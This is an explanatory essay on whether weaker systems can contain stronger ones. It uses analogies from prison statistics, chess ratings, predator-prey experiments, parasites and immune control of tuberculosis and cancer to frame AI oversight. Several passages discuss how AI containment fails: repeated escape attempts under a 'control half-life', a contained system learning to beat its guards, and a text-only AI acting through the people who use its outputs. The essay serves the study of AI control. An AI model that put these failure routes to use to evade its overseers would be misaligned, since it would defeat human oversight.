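# Can less capable systems reliably contain more capable ones?

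## What it means for a weaker system to contain a stronger one

Whether a less capable system can contain a more capable one must depend on something other than intelligence. A locked steel door can hold a clever prisoner, even though the door has no intelligence. A chess novice cannot referee a grandmaster's analysis, even though the novice knows the rules and can see the whole board. The gap in intelligence is wider between the door and the prisoner than between the novice and the grandmaster.

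Containment means keeping a system's effects within limits set by another party, whether or not the system would stay within them on its own. Ecologists began experimenting on a version of this problem in the 1930s, using predators and prey. Immunologists, computer-security engineers, economists and theorists of computation took it up later, mostly using their own terms. It is now a practical concern in artificial intelligence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, reports that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI within their own companies. It treats how less capable systems might "oversee and control more capable ones" as an open research question.

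### Weaker at what?

Calling a system "weaker" means little without naming a task. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in an online encyclopedia about AI alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), illustrates this with chess and tic-tac-toe. Anyone who could predict each move of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, could play at least as well by making those moves, so a weaker player cannot predict them all. In tic-tac-toe, however, a person who knows the basic strategies already plays perfectly, and no opponent, however intelligent, can do better than draw.

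Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) turn this into a simple model in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. Skill at a given task stays flat below some minimum of general ability. For example, the average toddler wins no games of chess. Above that minimum, they assume skill rises linearly with general ability until there is nothing left to improve, and then it goes flat again. A task favors the guard if its upper plateau is low enough for the guard to reach, because intelligence beyond that point gives the other side no further advantage.

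The stronger side may not stick to the task. The companion entry *real is rich* lists ways to win a real game of chess without playing good chess, such as bribing the opponent, annoying him, or switching the pieces while he looks away. A chess rating measures none of these. Another entry, *rich domain*, calls a domain rich when it has too many strategies for us to search and what we know of its workings doesn't let us confidently rule events out. Tic-tac-toe between two people at a real table is somewhat richer than tic-tac-toe as pure logic, which is at the poor end of the spectrum.

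People who certify locks have long dealt with this by specifying the kind of attack a lock must withstand. The DoD Lock Program's *Introduction to GSA approved Security Containers* gives the US government's ratings for cabinets that hold classified papers. A Class 5 cabinet must withstand 10 minutes of forced entry, 30 minutes of covert entry (the kind a trained inspector could detect afterwards) and 20 hours of surreptitious entry (the kind even an inspector would miss). A Class 6 cabinet has the same covert and surreptitious ratings but no forced-entry requirement. The ratings don't refer to the burglar's intelligence, and they cover only a limited time, which is sufficient if guards respond within it.

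### Blocking, judging, shaping motives, destroying

Discussions of control often confuse four things: blocking a party's effects, judging its outputs, shaping its motives, and destroying it. Prison systems are a convenient example for distinguishing the first three, because they use all three and publish figures on each.

Prison walls can hold people reliably even when the staff who process releases make mistakes. HMPPS (2026), the prison and probation service of England and Wales, recorded no escapes from inside its prisons in the year to March 2026, at the end of which *Offender management statistics quarterly* (2026) put the prison population at 87,342. In the same year, staff released 192 prisoners by mistake, typically because someone mislaid a warrant or miscalculated a sentence. Comparing these counts slightly overstates the walls' advantage, since releases of sentenced prisoners alone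 numbered 14,643 in the last quarter of 2025 and the error rate must have been well under 1%. Still, these failures of judgement occurred without anyone trying to deceive the staff, as HMPPS counts a release as an error only if neither the prisoner nor a third party deliberately played a part in it.

When prisoners are released on temporary licence, their return by a set time depends on their motives rather than on walls. HMPPS counted 404,005 such releases in the year and 51 failures to return. Governors choose who is released, however, so this excellent record would be a poor guide to what would happen if every prisoner were free to leave. In AI, the corresponding distinction is between alignment and control. *Position* (2026) argues that alignment shapes how a system behaves by default, whereas controllability concerns whether the system remains subject to authority when that default proves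 inadequate or unsafe. Containment is for cases where nobody can be sure that a system is well aligned, since a well-aligned system would not need it.

Containing a system also differs from destroying it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses "containment" for the emergency response to a system already out of control, and the system may survive as long as it loses the capacity to operate freely. The distinction matters more in biology, where a predator that eats all its prey has contained them only briefly.

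Supervision usually means judging a system's outputs or training its behaviour, as opposed to blocking its effects. When a developer uses the judgements to train the system, supervision also begins to shape its motives. Scalable oversight, the search for methods that let weaker supervisors judge stronger systems reliably, is a form of supervision, though researchers do not always separate supervision cleanly from blocking effects. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), the predecessor of the 2026 agenda, listed scalable oversight and containment as separate research areas but put the monitoring of untrusted systems under both.

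Blocking is attractive because it can work without any knowledge of the thing behind the barrier. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) compare it to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which drop by gravity when operators lose active control, and to pressure relief valves, which open at a set threshold whatever caused the pressure. They apply the idea to AI agents by proving properties of the software layer between the AI and the outside world. The proof assumes the AI could take any action, so it applies however capable the AI is. The guarantee holds only if every effect the AI has on the outside world passes through that layer, and it doesn't cover whether what the AI writes is true.

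That last exclusion is serious because people usually want to use what the contained system produces. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that users can act on information from a system with only a text interface, so an assessment of containment has to include influence through people. A grandmaster in a locked room does no harm but is also no help. Once someone outside wants to act on the grandmaster's analysis, the lock doesn't protect them, and safety again depends on the novice referee's judgment.

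### Putting a number on the gap

The capability gap is how much better one system is than another at a stated task. Chess players have a standard measure for it in the Elo rating, after the Hungarian-American physicist Arpad Elo. Only differences between ratings carry meaning. If the stronger player's rating exceeds the weaker player's by some gap, the weaker player's chance is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

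With a gap of 400 points, the exponent is 1, so p = 1/(1 + 10), or 1 in 11. Each further 400 points multiplies the odds against the weaker side by ten.

The International Chess Federation, FIDE (2023), still uses a table that Elo derived from the bell curve, and the table's figures differ slightly from the formula's.

| Rating gap | Weaker side, by the formula | Weaker side, by FIDE's table |
|---|---|---|
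| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 24% | 24% |
| 400 | 9.1% | 8% |
| 600 | 3.1% | 2% |
| 800 | 1.0% | 0% |

The two columns differ at large gaps, which are the ones of most interest for containment, and real games do not fully match either. Friedel (2025), in *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule*, quotes a count by the chess statistician Jeff Sonas of 199 games in which players rated 2600 to 2799 met opponents rated below 2000. The favourites scored 96.5%, leaving 3.5% for the underdogs. The gap in every game exceeded 600 points, so FIDE's table would give the underdogs at most 2% and the formula about 3%. Their 3.5% amounts to only seven points, too few to reject the formula, and some of them may have been improving players whose ratings lagged behind their skill. Still, the result suggests caution about using the curve to estimate exact chances at very large gaps.

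Chess scores also count a draw as half a win, so a player can score one point in eleven games by winning one or by drawing two. The difference matters for a guard, because a draw often leaves the other party where it was. The formula gives a probability of success only when a contest has no draws.

To apply this to containment, Engels and colleagues give each AI model one rating for guarding and another for getting past a guard, both separate from its general ability. They measured these ratings in four oversight games. Containment depends on the gap between the guard's guarding rating and its opponent's evading rating, which can favour the guard even when it is weaker at nearly everything else. By the same formula, a guard that succeeds 99 times in 100 has a guarding rating about 800 points above its opponent's evading rating, however much lower its general ability is.

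### One attempt and many

Reliability is the chance that containment holds, and a reliability figure is useful only if we know whether it refers to a single attempt or a whole period. Suppose a barrier stops 99% of attempts, and each attempt is independent. The chance that it stops n attempts in a row is 0.99^n, which is almost exactly one half when n = 69.

Engels and colleagues call the corresponding length of time the control half-life. With a 1% failure rate, the half-life is 69 years if attempts come once a year and less than three days if they come once an hour. To have a 99% chance of stopping all 69 attempts, the guard would need to cut its failure rate per attempt from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 6,900. The other remedy is to allow fewer attempts, and Engels and colleagues note that policy and system design may help considerably with this.

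Prison transport is a real example of the same arithmetic. In the year to March 2026, contractors for HMPPS made 589,420 escort journeys with prisoners, and 11 ended in an escape, a success rate of 99.998%. At that rate, the chance of a full year without any escape is about 1 in 60,000. Most prisoners on most journeys presumably don't try to escape, so reliability against a determined escaper must be lower than this per-journey figure. Escapes are also often temporary. Of the 14 people who escaped from escorts of all kinds that year, only 4 were still at large after 30 days. The half-life calculation assumes that the first failure is permanent, but a much lower reliability may be tolerable where the guard can recapture what got out.

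The weakest assumption in the calculation is that the attempts are independent. This requires the chance of failure to be the same at the fortieth attempt as at the first, whatever happened in between. A contained party that learns from each attempt violates this assumption.

Some ranchers protect livestock from wolves with fladry, a cord hung with flags that wolves are reluctant to cross, although it could not physically stop them. *Wolf Depredation Trends and the Use of Fladry Barriers to Protect Livestock* (2003) describes two 60-day trials around cattle pastures in Alberta, in which wolves approached the flags 23 times and never crossed, while wolves killed cattle on neighbouring ranches. Even if the approaches were independent, 23 successes would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 12% per approach. On a ranch in Idaho, four wolves crossed the flags and killed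 cattle after 61 days of exposure. The natural explanation is that the wolves learned the flags were harmless, but the size of the enclosed area may also have mattered, since the Idaho ranch covered 400 hectares and the Alberta pastures 25.

According to Colorado Outdoors' *Fladry* (2026), staff at Colorado's wildlife agency know that wolves quickly learn the flags are harmless, and they now plan for it. They add an electric wire to some barriers, which extends the useful life from days to weeks. They also aim to take the flags down within 90 days and avoid hanging them too densely across neighbouring ranches. In nearly four years, they have confirmed no livestock kills inside the flags. That record reflects the whole routine, including taking the flags down, so it can't be used to predict how a permanent fence of flags would perform.

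Dependence between attempts can also help the guard. A guard who repairs each weakness after a failed attempt becomes harder to beat, and a discouraged prisoner may stop trying. Whether dependence helps the guard or the prisoner more depends on who learns faster, and a large capability gap is a reason to expect the prisoner to learn faster.

### Three questions for any case

When a weaker system appears to contain a stronger one, it helps to ask what advantage the weaker system has, whether that advantage depends on understanding the stronger system, and whether it shrinks as the capability gap grows.

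The steel door's advantage is its hardness. The people who install it don't need to know what the prisoner is thinking, and the steel is just as hard for a cleverer prisoner, although better tools and more skill with locks shorten the time the door holds. The flags depend on how wolves react to them, and wolves can outgrow that reaction. The novice referee is a mixed case, because knowing the rules is enough to reject an illegal move by any player, however strong, but doesn't help in judging whether a legal move is good.

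## From 1934: predators, prey and parasites

Prey species have lived for millions of years alongside predators that can outrun and kill any individual prey animal. This is containment only in a loose sense, because nobody sets limits for the predators, but something does limit their effects.

### Gause's test tubes

In *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), the Soviet biologist Georgii Gause described experiments with two single-celled organisms. *Paramecium caudatum* eats bacteria, and *Didinium nasutum* eats *Paramecium*, needing a fresh one about every three hours. *Didinium* seizes whatever it bumps into rather than chasing its prey.

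Gause put five *Paramecium* into half a cubic centimetre of clear oat broth and added three *Didinium* two days later. The *Didinium* multiplied, ate every *Paramecium* and then starved. He repeated the experiment many times, adding the predators earlier or later and sometimes using vessels that held hundreds of thousands of cells, and always got the same result.

Gause then left the sediment in the broth. *Paramecium* can enter the sediment and *Didinium* can't, so in some tubes the predators starved while a few prey survived and later repopulated the water. He could no longer predict what would happen in any one tube. In one experiment he checked 30 tubes after two days, and in four of them the predators had already eaten all the prey. In another he checked 25 tubes after six days, and eight held only prey. Prey sometimes strayed out of the sediment or were poorly hidden in it, and a knock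 to the tube could shake them loose.

Gause observed that *Paramecium* enter the sediment in the same way whether or not a predator is present. Like the steel door, the refuge therefore protected them without their needing to know about the predator, and a faster *Didinium* would have got no further into it.

In a third set of experiments, Gause used dishes with no refuge and added one *Paramecium* and one *Didinium* every third day. The first *Didinium* found nothing to eat and died, and the *Paramecium* multiplied. The next *Didinium* had plenty of food, and its descendants ate all the prey. The prey that Gause added after that started a new cycle. Both species kept reappearing only because he kept adding them.

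### What the equations leave out

Gause was testing a mathematical prediction that predators and prey would cycle forever without any such help. Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra had each derived it in the 1920s. Macmillan's *Populations of consumers and consumed populations fluctuate in regular cycles*, a chapter of an ecology textbook, writes their model with N for the number of prey and P for the number of predators:

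dN/dt = rN − cNP

dP/dt = acNP − mP

The first line gives the rate at which prey numbers change. Without predators, prey multiply at a rate r per head, so their numbers grow at a rate rN. Predators and prey meet at random, so the number of meetings is proportional to N times P, and c measures how efficiently predators turn meetings into kills. The second line gives the rate at which predator numbers change. Predators convert each kill into new predators with efficiency a and die at a rate m per head.

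Prey numbers hold steady when P = r/c, and predator numbers hold steady when N = m/(ac). Away from this equilibrium, the two populations cycle, with predator numbers rising and falling after prey numbers. The predators never wipe out the prey, because when prey are scarce, predators starve and the surviving prey have time to breed.

The size of c is one measure of the capability gap. If predators become ten times better at catching prey, the balance point falls to a tenth as many prey and a tenth as many predators, but neither number reaches zero. Taken literally, the model implies that prey can survive predators of any ability, because a better predator runs out of food sooner.

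Gause's experiments in tubes show how this can fail. Animals come in whole numbers, so a population balanced at a very low density can die out by chance. Gause calculated that the balance point for his two species was low enough for chance to destroy the cycles. *Didinium* also keeps breeding after food runs out. When Gause moved three normal *Didinium* into a medium without prey, there were on average 7.1 a day later, smaller than before but still able to attack. Starvation eventually stopped the predators, but only after they had eaten all the prey.

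He produced roughly the predicted cycles with much gentler predators, two species of *Paramecium* that eat yeast, but he had to stir the liquid slowly and remove some of the predators. Leo Luckinbill (1973), in *Coexistence in laboratory populations of Paramecium aurelia and its predator Didinium nasutum*, went back to the fiercer predator, *Didinium*, and thickened the liquid with methyl cellulose. Predator and prey met less often and coexisted for longer, though the predators' delayed response still made the swings in numbers grow.

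The equations leave out delays of this kind and any limit on prey numbers other than predation. They also assume that a predator eats in proportion to the prey around it, however many there are, whereas real predators fill up and need time to handle each catch. Macmillan explains that when prey are scarce, the remaining ones may all fit into hiding places, predators get less practice at spotting them, and some predators switch to a more common species. The model omits all three of these effects, which protect a prey species once it is rare.

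Jones (1975) notes in *Stability Implications of Dispersal Linked Ecological Models* that even the model's endless cycling breaks down with the smallest change to the form of the equations. His main complaint is that such models treat all the animals as if they lived at a single point. He observes that the laboratory systems in which predators and prey had coexisted relied on refuges, on reintroducing prey from outside, or on surroundings where the prey could spread more easily than the predators.

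### Mites on oranges

In *Experimental studies on predation* (1958), Carl Huffaker, an entomologist at the University of California, Berkeley, took the last of these approaches. He kept a plant-eating mite that lives on oranges together with a predatory mite that eats it. He set out trays of oranges and rubber balls and covered part of each orange to control how much food it offered. In most experiments he started with 20 female prey and added two female predators 11 days later. Without predators, the prey levelled off at between 5,500 and 8,000. With predators, the prey multiplied once and then crashed after the predators ate all or nearly all of them, and the predators died out. Spreading the oranges further apart delayed the crash but didn't prevent it.

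The predatory mites travel on foot, while the prey can also spin a silk line and drift on the air. Huffaker used this difference. He laid a maze of Vaseline between the oranges to slow mites on foot, and put up wooden pegs from which the prey could launch themselves into the breeze from an electric fan. His most elaborate layout had 120 oranges, each with a twentieth of its surface exposed and one prey mite on it at the start. The two populations there rose and fell three times over eight months.

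| Layout | Exposed surface, in whole oranges | Waves |
|---|---|---|
| 4 half-exposed oranges, close together | 2 | 1 |
| 4 half-exposed oranges among 36 rubber balls | 2 | 1 |
| 6 fully exposed oranges, close together | 6 | 1 |
| 120 oranges, a twentieth exposed, Vaseline | 6 | 1 |
| 120 oranges, a twentieth exposed, Vaseline, pegs and fan | 6 | 3 |

Easier travel for the prey is the most likely explanation for the difference. The last three layouts offered the same amount of food, so food alone can't explain it. Scattering the food can't either, since 120 oranges without pegs or a fan gave a single wave. But Huffaker also changed how he distributed the prey at the start, and if he ran each layout only once, chance could have affected the results.

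Huffaker concluded that prey don't need an absolutely secure refuge. The predators could reach every orange and would eventually kill all the prey on any one of them, but the prey species survived because some had already left. Gause had cited a natural example, scale insects on desert shrubs in New Mexico. Their enemies destroy each patch in turn, while wind and birds' feet carry larvae to new shrubs.

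This protection depended on the prey keeping a head start. In 1958 they lost it after the third wave, when the predators ate too many of them and the system collapsed. In 1963, Huffaker and colleagues tried again using three wire shelves in a cabinet, with the food widely spread, and the two species coexisted for 490 days, until disease ended the experiment. When the researchers tripled the food and changed nothing else, the predators overexploited the prey at the end of the first crash every time. The extra food increased the number of prey, which fed more predators than the difficulty of searching could hold back, so the more numerous prey were less safe.

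### Running for life or for dinner

These experiments lasted from a few months to little more than a year, too short for either side to evolve much. Dawkins and Krebs, in *Arms races between and within species* (1979), gave a reason to think that over longer periods prey could keep up with a predator that might otherwise improve until no refuge or head start was enough. When an adaptation on one side provokes a counter-adaptation on the other, an arms race may escalate, and the side under stronger selection may evolve faster. They called one source of unequal selection the life–dinner principle. The idea goes back to Aesop, according to Wiktionary's *life-dinner principle*: the rabbit outruns the fox because the rabbit is running for its life and the fox only for its dinner. A rabbit that loses the race has no more young, while a fox that loses can still have cubs, so genes for slow running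 should disappear from rabbits faster than from foxes.

The argument is sound for a single chase, but selection acts over a lifetime, and a fox that loses every race starves. The strength of selection also depends on how often the two sides meet. If a predator is so rare that it kills one prey animal in a thousand per generation, a mutation that made prey completely immune to it would raise their survival by only about a tenth of a percent. Selection is stronger on the predator in this case, because a predator that can't catch anything leaves no offspring.

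Diet matters for a similar reason. Wadhawan (2013) points out that a predator specialised on one prey species is more likely to match each improvement in it than a predator with a varied diet, which has to keep up with several species at once. Some prey are also dangerous to eat. Frozen Evolution's *XVIII.4 Coevolution often resembles an arms race*, part of an online textbook, gives the example of garter snakes and the rough-skinned newt, whose skin contains the nerve poison tetrodotoxin. The snakes have evolved resistance, but a snake without enough of it may die from eating a newt.

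The life–dinner principle is therefore best read as describing one pressure among several. It doesn't predict that prey will be better than their predators at any particular thing, such as running, and the best available measurements show they are often worse.

### Why slower prey still escape

For *Biomechanics of predator–prey arms race in lion, zebra, cheetah and impala* (2018), Wilson, Hubel and colleagues fitted tracking collars to wild animals in Botswana and recorded more than 5,500 runs by five cheetahs, seven impala, nine lions and seven zebras. They also measured the power of single muscle fibres from small hind-leg samples. Across the two pairs (lion and zebra, cheetah and impala), the predators had 20% more powerful muscle fibres, 37% greater acceleration and 72% greater deceleration than their prey.

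| Predator's advantage | Cheetah over impala | Lion over zebra |
|---|---|---|
| Muscle fibre power | 19% | 20% |
| Top speed in ordinary use | 44% | 31% |
| Acceleration | 50% | 24% |
| Deceleration | 73% | 70% |
| Turning | 15% | 10% |

The muscle difference between cheetah and impala is not statistically significant by itself, but the other differences are large and all favour the predator. The smallest difference is in turning.

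An impala that tries to outrun a cheetah is therefore competing where it is weak. Wilson and colleagues simulated the last two strides of a hunt to see what the impala should do instead. In each stride an animal can reach any point within a roughly elliptical area, whose size depends on how hard it can accelerate, brake and turn. The prey moves first and the predator reacts one stride later. The chance of capture is the share of the prey's area that the predator can also reach.

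Running flat out was a poor tactic for prey in the simulation. An animal at top speed can't accelerate further, so it has fewer places to go and the predator can anticipate them. A slower animal can also turn more tightly, because the radius of a turn is the square of the speed divided by the sideways acceleration. If a lion running at 14 metres per second chases a zebra running at 10, and both have the same sideways acceleration, the zebra's turning circle has about half the radius of the lion's. Giving the lion its measured 10% advantage in turning barely changes this.

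The prey's advantage is that it decides when and where to turn, and the predator has to respond. The prey doesn't need to understand the predator, only to notice that it is close. This advantage shrinks as the gap in athletic ability grows, since a more athletic predator in the simulation caught more prey. Below about 80% of the predator's real performance, its success rate fell steeply towards a level too low to feed it, so its superiority is roughly what it needs to stay alive.

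The news agency AFP reported in *Big cats in evolutionary arms race with prey* (2018) that no collared predator chased a collared prey animal during the fieldwork, so the hunts are simulated. The simulated success rates were close to real ones, but the simulation leaves out the stalk before the chase. It predicted that a single African wild dog hunting impala would succeed in 8.2% of hunts, while the real rate was 15.5%. Wilson and colleagues think opportunistic catches explain the difference.

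Predators haven't improved to the point of catching everything, partly because each improvement makes them worse off in some other way. Powerful muscle burns more energy, which matters to an animal that has to travel far for food and water. Emily Bennitt, one of Wilson's co-authors, said in Free Malaysia Today's *Big cats in evolutionary arms race with prey, study says* (2018) that cheetahs must be light to be fast and agile, so they can't subdue larger prey. A zebra is therefore safer from cheetahs than an impala is, even though the zebra is slower.

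### Parasites that steer larger hosts

Some parasites control what a more complex animal does. The fungus *Ophiocordyceps*, which has no nervous system, infects a carpenter ant and grows inside it. After some weeks the ant leaves its usual trails, climbs a plant, clamps its jaws onto a leaf or twig and dies there. A stalk then grows out of the ant's head and sheds spores where other ants forage. Three-dimensional reconstructions of infected ants showed fungal cells throughout the body and wrapped around the muscle fibres, but none in the brain. The fungus probably uses chemicals to affect the brain from outside, and may act on the muscles directly.

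The jewel wasp is a less extreme case because it has a brain, but it is much smaller than the cockroaches it hunts. Its first sting, into the thorax, briefly paralyses the cockroach's front legs, which keeps it still enough for a second, more precise sting into the nerve centres in its head. Afterwards the cockroach can still walk but rarely starts walking on its own. The wasp leads it by an antenna to a burrow, lays an egg on it and seals the entrance, and the larva then eats the cockroach alive.

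In both cases the weaker party has access to the inside of the stronger one. The wasp could not hold a struggling cockroach by force for long, and the fungus could not push an ant up a stem. Each acts on a few parts of the host that govern a particular behaviour, and the host's own body supplies the movement. These methods evolved by trial and error over a very long time, so neither parasite needs anything we would call understanding.

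The life–dinner principle helps explain why the hosts haven't evolved a way to stop this. Frozen Evolution notes that a parasite that fails to exploit its host dies, whereas the host usually loses only some fitness. The fungus and the wasp are untypical because they kill their hosts, but their rarity weakens the selection on hosts to resist them. Every living jewel wasp descends from an unbroken line of females that stung successfully, while most cockroaches never meet a jewel wasp. Infected ants are also workers, which normally leave no offspring, so the colony loses some labour but seldom a breeder.

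This kind of control doesn't obviously weaken as the host becomes more complex, provided the relevant parts stay where they are. But it is very narrow. A fungus adapted to one ant species may kill another without being able to steer it. The wasp's sting produces one useful behaviour in a few kinds of cockroach, and the wasp couldn't work out where to sting an animal with an unfamiliar nervous system. Microbes that evolve faster than their hosts pose the opposite problem, because the target keeps changing.

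### When a new predator arrives

In these cases, almost everything that protected prey protected the population rather than each individual. The *Paramecium* in open water died, as did the mites on most of the oranges, and turning well improves an impala's odds in one hunt among many. Survival by dispersal works for a species with thousands of members, which can lose most of them and recover. It doesn't help a party that has only one copy of what it must protect, or that can't tolerate a single failure.

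The balance also depends on which two species are involved. In the Lotka–Volterra equations, prey can increase only while there are fewer than r/c predators, where r is the prey's growth rate and c is the predators' hunting efficiency. A species that breeds slowly can therefore tolerate very few efficient hunters. The ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson (1957) observed that long lives and long generation times help keep a population steady, but become a disadvantage when a powerful new predator appears. A species with these traits cannot replace its losses quickly.

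A newcomer may not depend on any one prey species, either. *History of Ecological Sciences, Part 55*, by Egerton, recounts that planters brought mongooses to Jamaica in 1872 to kill the rats in their sugar cane, and that the mongooses turned to other prey. Starvation limited the predators in Gause's tubes and on Huffaker's oranges, but predators with a choice of food don't starve when one species becomes rare, so they can keep killing it until none are left. Jamaica's native animals were not protected by that limit, and they had not evolved alongside mongooses for many generations, as impala and cheetah did to become so closely matched.

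## From 1957: how the immune system contains infection and cancer

Impala can keep up with cheetahs partly because both take years to produce a new generation. Bacteria reproduce much faster than people. *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, can divide every 20 minutes in rich broth. At that rate, it would go through more than 600,000 generations in one human generation of about 25 years. Even *Mycobacterium tuberculosis*, the unusually slow bacterium that causes tuberculosis (TB), divides about once a day. If people could resist microbes only by inheriting better genes, the microbes would have thousands of generations to evolve a way around each improvement.

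A human is far more complex than a bacterium and is weaker only at adapting quickly. Vertebrates compensate with immune cells that evolve inside the body at a pace closer to a microbe's.

### Selection among cells

Antibodies are proteins that stick to particular molecules (antigens), often on the surface of a microbe, and either block the microbe or mark it for destruction. Many immunologists once thought that the body shaped each antibody using the antigen as a mould. *Living in a Hostile World* traces this template theory to Fritz Breinl and Felix Haurowitz in 1930. The theory couldn't explain why newborn babies already have antibodies to antigens they have never encountered, or why a second exposure brings a faster and stronger response than the first.

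In 1955 the Danish immunologist Niels Jerne proposed that the body makes a wide range of antibodies in advance and that an antigen merely selects those that fit. Two years later the Australian virologist Frank Macfarlane Burnet moved the selection from antibodies to cells. *The Quest for Antibodies and Other Acquired Immune Receptors* explains that in his theory each lymphocyte (a type of white blood cell) carries receptors of a single shape. When an antigen fits them, the cell multiplies, and its descendants release antibodies of the same shape. Burnet called this clonal selection. According to *Toward a molecular understanding of adaptive immunity*, he thought that only growing clones from single cells could settle the matter. He had no experimental support for the theory at the time, but later experiments proved him right.

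This kind of selection is fast. An activated lymphocyte can divide at least twice a day, so one cell could have about 16,000 (2^14) descendants after a week.

It also needs an enormous range of receptors to select from. *How does the immune system learn to distinguish between good and evil?* notes that the human genome has no room for a separate gene for each of the billions of antibodies in one person. Developing cells instead produce this variety by shuffling gene segments. An antibody has heavy and light chains. For the heavy chain, a cell joins one of about 40 segments of one type to one of 23 of another and one of 6 of a third, which gives 40 × 23 × 6 = 5,520 combinations. The light chain has about 320 combinations, so pairing the two gives about 1.8 million. Cells also add and remove DNA letters at random where the segments join, which raises the total far into the billions.

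The shuffling doesn't depend on which microbes the person will meet, so it can produce a receptor that happens to fit a virus that didn't exist when the person was born.

Some random receptors will also fit the body's own molecules, a danger that the German immunologist Paul Ehrlich had named *horror autotoxicus* at the start of the century. Burnet proposed that the body destroys cells with these receptors while they are immature, and two earlier findings supported him. *Transplant Tolerance, Not Only Clonal Deletion* describes the first, Ray Owen's observation that twin calves that share a placenta carry each other's blood cells for life. The second came in 1953, when Peter Medawar's group gave cells from an unrelated donor to mice very early in life and found that the mice later accepted the donor's tissue. An immature cell usually dies if it binds strongly to whatever is around it. Nearly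 everything around it at that stage belongs to the body, so the body needs no list of its own molecules.

Once an infection begins, the cells that make antibodies evolve further. In a step called somatic hypermutation, they mutate their antibody genes at about one letter in a thousand per division, roughly a million times the normal rate. The parts of the genes that shape the binding site are about 720 letters long, and about three-quarters of changes alter the protein, so a cell has roughly an even chance of changing its antibody each time it divides. Most changes have no effect on binding or weaken it. The cells compete for antigen and for signals from other lymphocytes. Those that bind best get more of both, and most of the rest die. After a few weeks, the antibodies bind much more tightly than the originals did.

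Some of the improved cells survive for years as memory cells, so the body already has many cells that fit the same microbe if it infects again. The first response takes a week or more to build, and until then the body relies on cruder inborn defences. Influenza viruses change their surfaces fast enough that antibodies from a few years ago often fit them poorly, and selection has to start again from the cells that still bind.

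### A wall around tuberculosis

Some microbes survive the immune response, and the body may then wall them in. When someone inhales *M. tuberculosis*, cells called macrophages swallow the bacteria but often fail to kill them. More macrophages gather and lymphocytes surround them, forming a compact lump called a granuloma. Inside it, lymphocytes release signals that make the macrophages better at killing, and the crowding limits the bacteria's oxygen and their chances of spreading. *New approaches in the diagnosis and treatment of latent tuberculosis infection* notes that some granulomas suppress the bacteria while others help them persist.

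A granuloma's wall also depends on the continuous activity of its cells to contain infection. One of their signals is tumour necrosis factor (TNF), which doctors block with drugs to treat rheumatoid arthritis and similar diseases. Behr, Edelstein and Ramakrishnan (2019), in *Is Mycobacterium tuberculosis infection life long?*, cite an experiment in macaques in which blocking TNF let tuberculosis spread through the body, although the granulomas kept their normal structure.

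The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates in *Tuberculosis* (2026) that about a quarter of the world's population has had a TB infection, and that 5–10% of infected people eventually fall ill. WHO's *The Global Health Observatory* puts the risk at about 5% in the first two years and much lower after that. So most failures of containment come early, and a half-life calculation that assumed a constant failure rate would badly underestimate how long containment lasts in the remaining cases. Still, so many people catch the infection that 10.6 million fell ill with TB in 2025, and 1.13 million died of it.

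Behr and colleagues argue that most of the about two billion people in these figures have no live TB bacteria left, whereas the traditional reading is that they all hold live bacteria in check for life. The standard tests detect an immune reaction to TB, which can outlast the infection, so they can't show whether someone is still infected. In a large American trial from the 1950s and 1960s, a year of the drug isoniazid cut later TB by about 60%, but the treated people still tested positive up to nine years afterwards.

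Their main evidence comes from people who tested positive and then lost part of their immune defences. If nearly all of them still carried live bacteria, many should have fallen ill.

| What weakened immunity | Share of people testing positive who developed TB |
|---|---|
| Infliximab, a TNF blocker | 0.6–4.9% |
| HIV | 2.5–11.3% |
| Organ transplant | 4.4–11.3% |
| Stem cell transplant | 0–10% |

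Behr and colleagues conclude that between 1% and 11% of people who test positive still carry bacteria able to cause disease. The true share could be higher, because the drugs only weaken immunity and some people could have kept their bacteria contained throughout. This is least likely among the stem cell patients, whose treatment suppresses immunity more deeply than any of the others. At most a tenth of them developed TB, and some of those cases may have been new infections. Vaccination can also cause false positives, which would make the share look too small, but Behr and colleagues checked vaccine use in each country and found no sign of this. Some bacteria may also survive without being able to cause disease again, though they think that would be extraordinary, given how readily other long-dormant infections return when immunity fails.

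More recently, *Insights into protection against Mycobacterium tuberculosis infection* also reported strong evidence from primates that the body can clear the bacteria completely. In *Estimating the global burden of viable Mycobacterium tuberculosis infection*, Schwalb, Dodd and colleagues (2026) estimated that 289 million people, or 3.7% of the world's population, carried live TB bacteria in 2022, and that nearly half of them had caught the infection within the previous two years. They assumed, using figures from an earlier model, that 81% of infected people no longer carry live bacteria after one year and 97% after ten, so their estimate isn't independent evidence that people clear TB. The total rises considerably if clearance is slower, and Schwalb and colleagues say that direct data on clearance are limited.

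If they are right, TB is an example of containment in far fewer people than the textbooks suggested, and in most people the granuloma holds the bacteria only until the body clears the infection. That leaves perhaps 150 million people who have carried live bacteria for more than two years, each with a low risk of disease. Many depend on the granuloma without knowing it, and no available test can identify them.

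### Tumours in equilibrium

Cancer cells are harder to target than bacteria in one respect, because they descend from the body's own cells and the immune system has already removed most lymphocytes that would react to such cells. They also mutate and compete within the body, so selection favours any that the immune system fails to detect or kill.

Koebel, Vermi and colleagues (2007), in *Adaptive immunity maintains occult cancer in an equilibrium state*, tested whether immunity can hold a cancer in check without eliminating it. They gave mice a low dose of the carcinogen 3-methylcholanthrene and waited 200 days. They then took the mice that had no growing tumours and gave them antibodies that removed their T cells, which kill abnormal cells and direct other immune cells, and blocked interferon-gamma, one of the signals T cells use. According to *Different evasion strategies in multiple myeloma*,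 tumours quickly appeared at the injection site in half of them. LabOnline's *Editing cancer with the immune system* reports that some tumours still grew out when the researchers waited up to 400 days, a large part of a mouse's life.

The carcinogen might have been producing new cancers when the treatment began. To check, the researchers repeated the experiment in mice born without T cells or antibodies. *Lessons from Cancer Immunoediting in Cutaneous Melanoma* explains that the treatment made no difference in those mice, so it doesn't cause late tumours by itself. The cancer was already present in the normal mice, whose small, stable lumps contained abnormal cells that formed tumours when the researchers moved them into mice with weak immunity.

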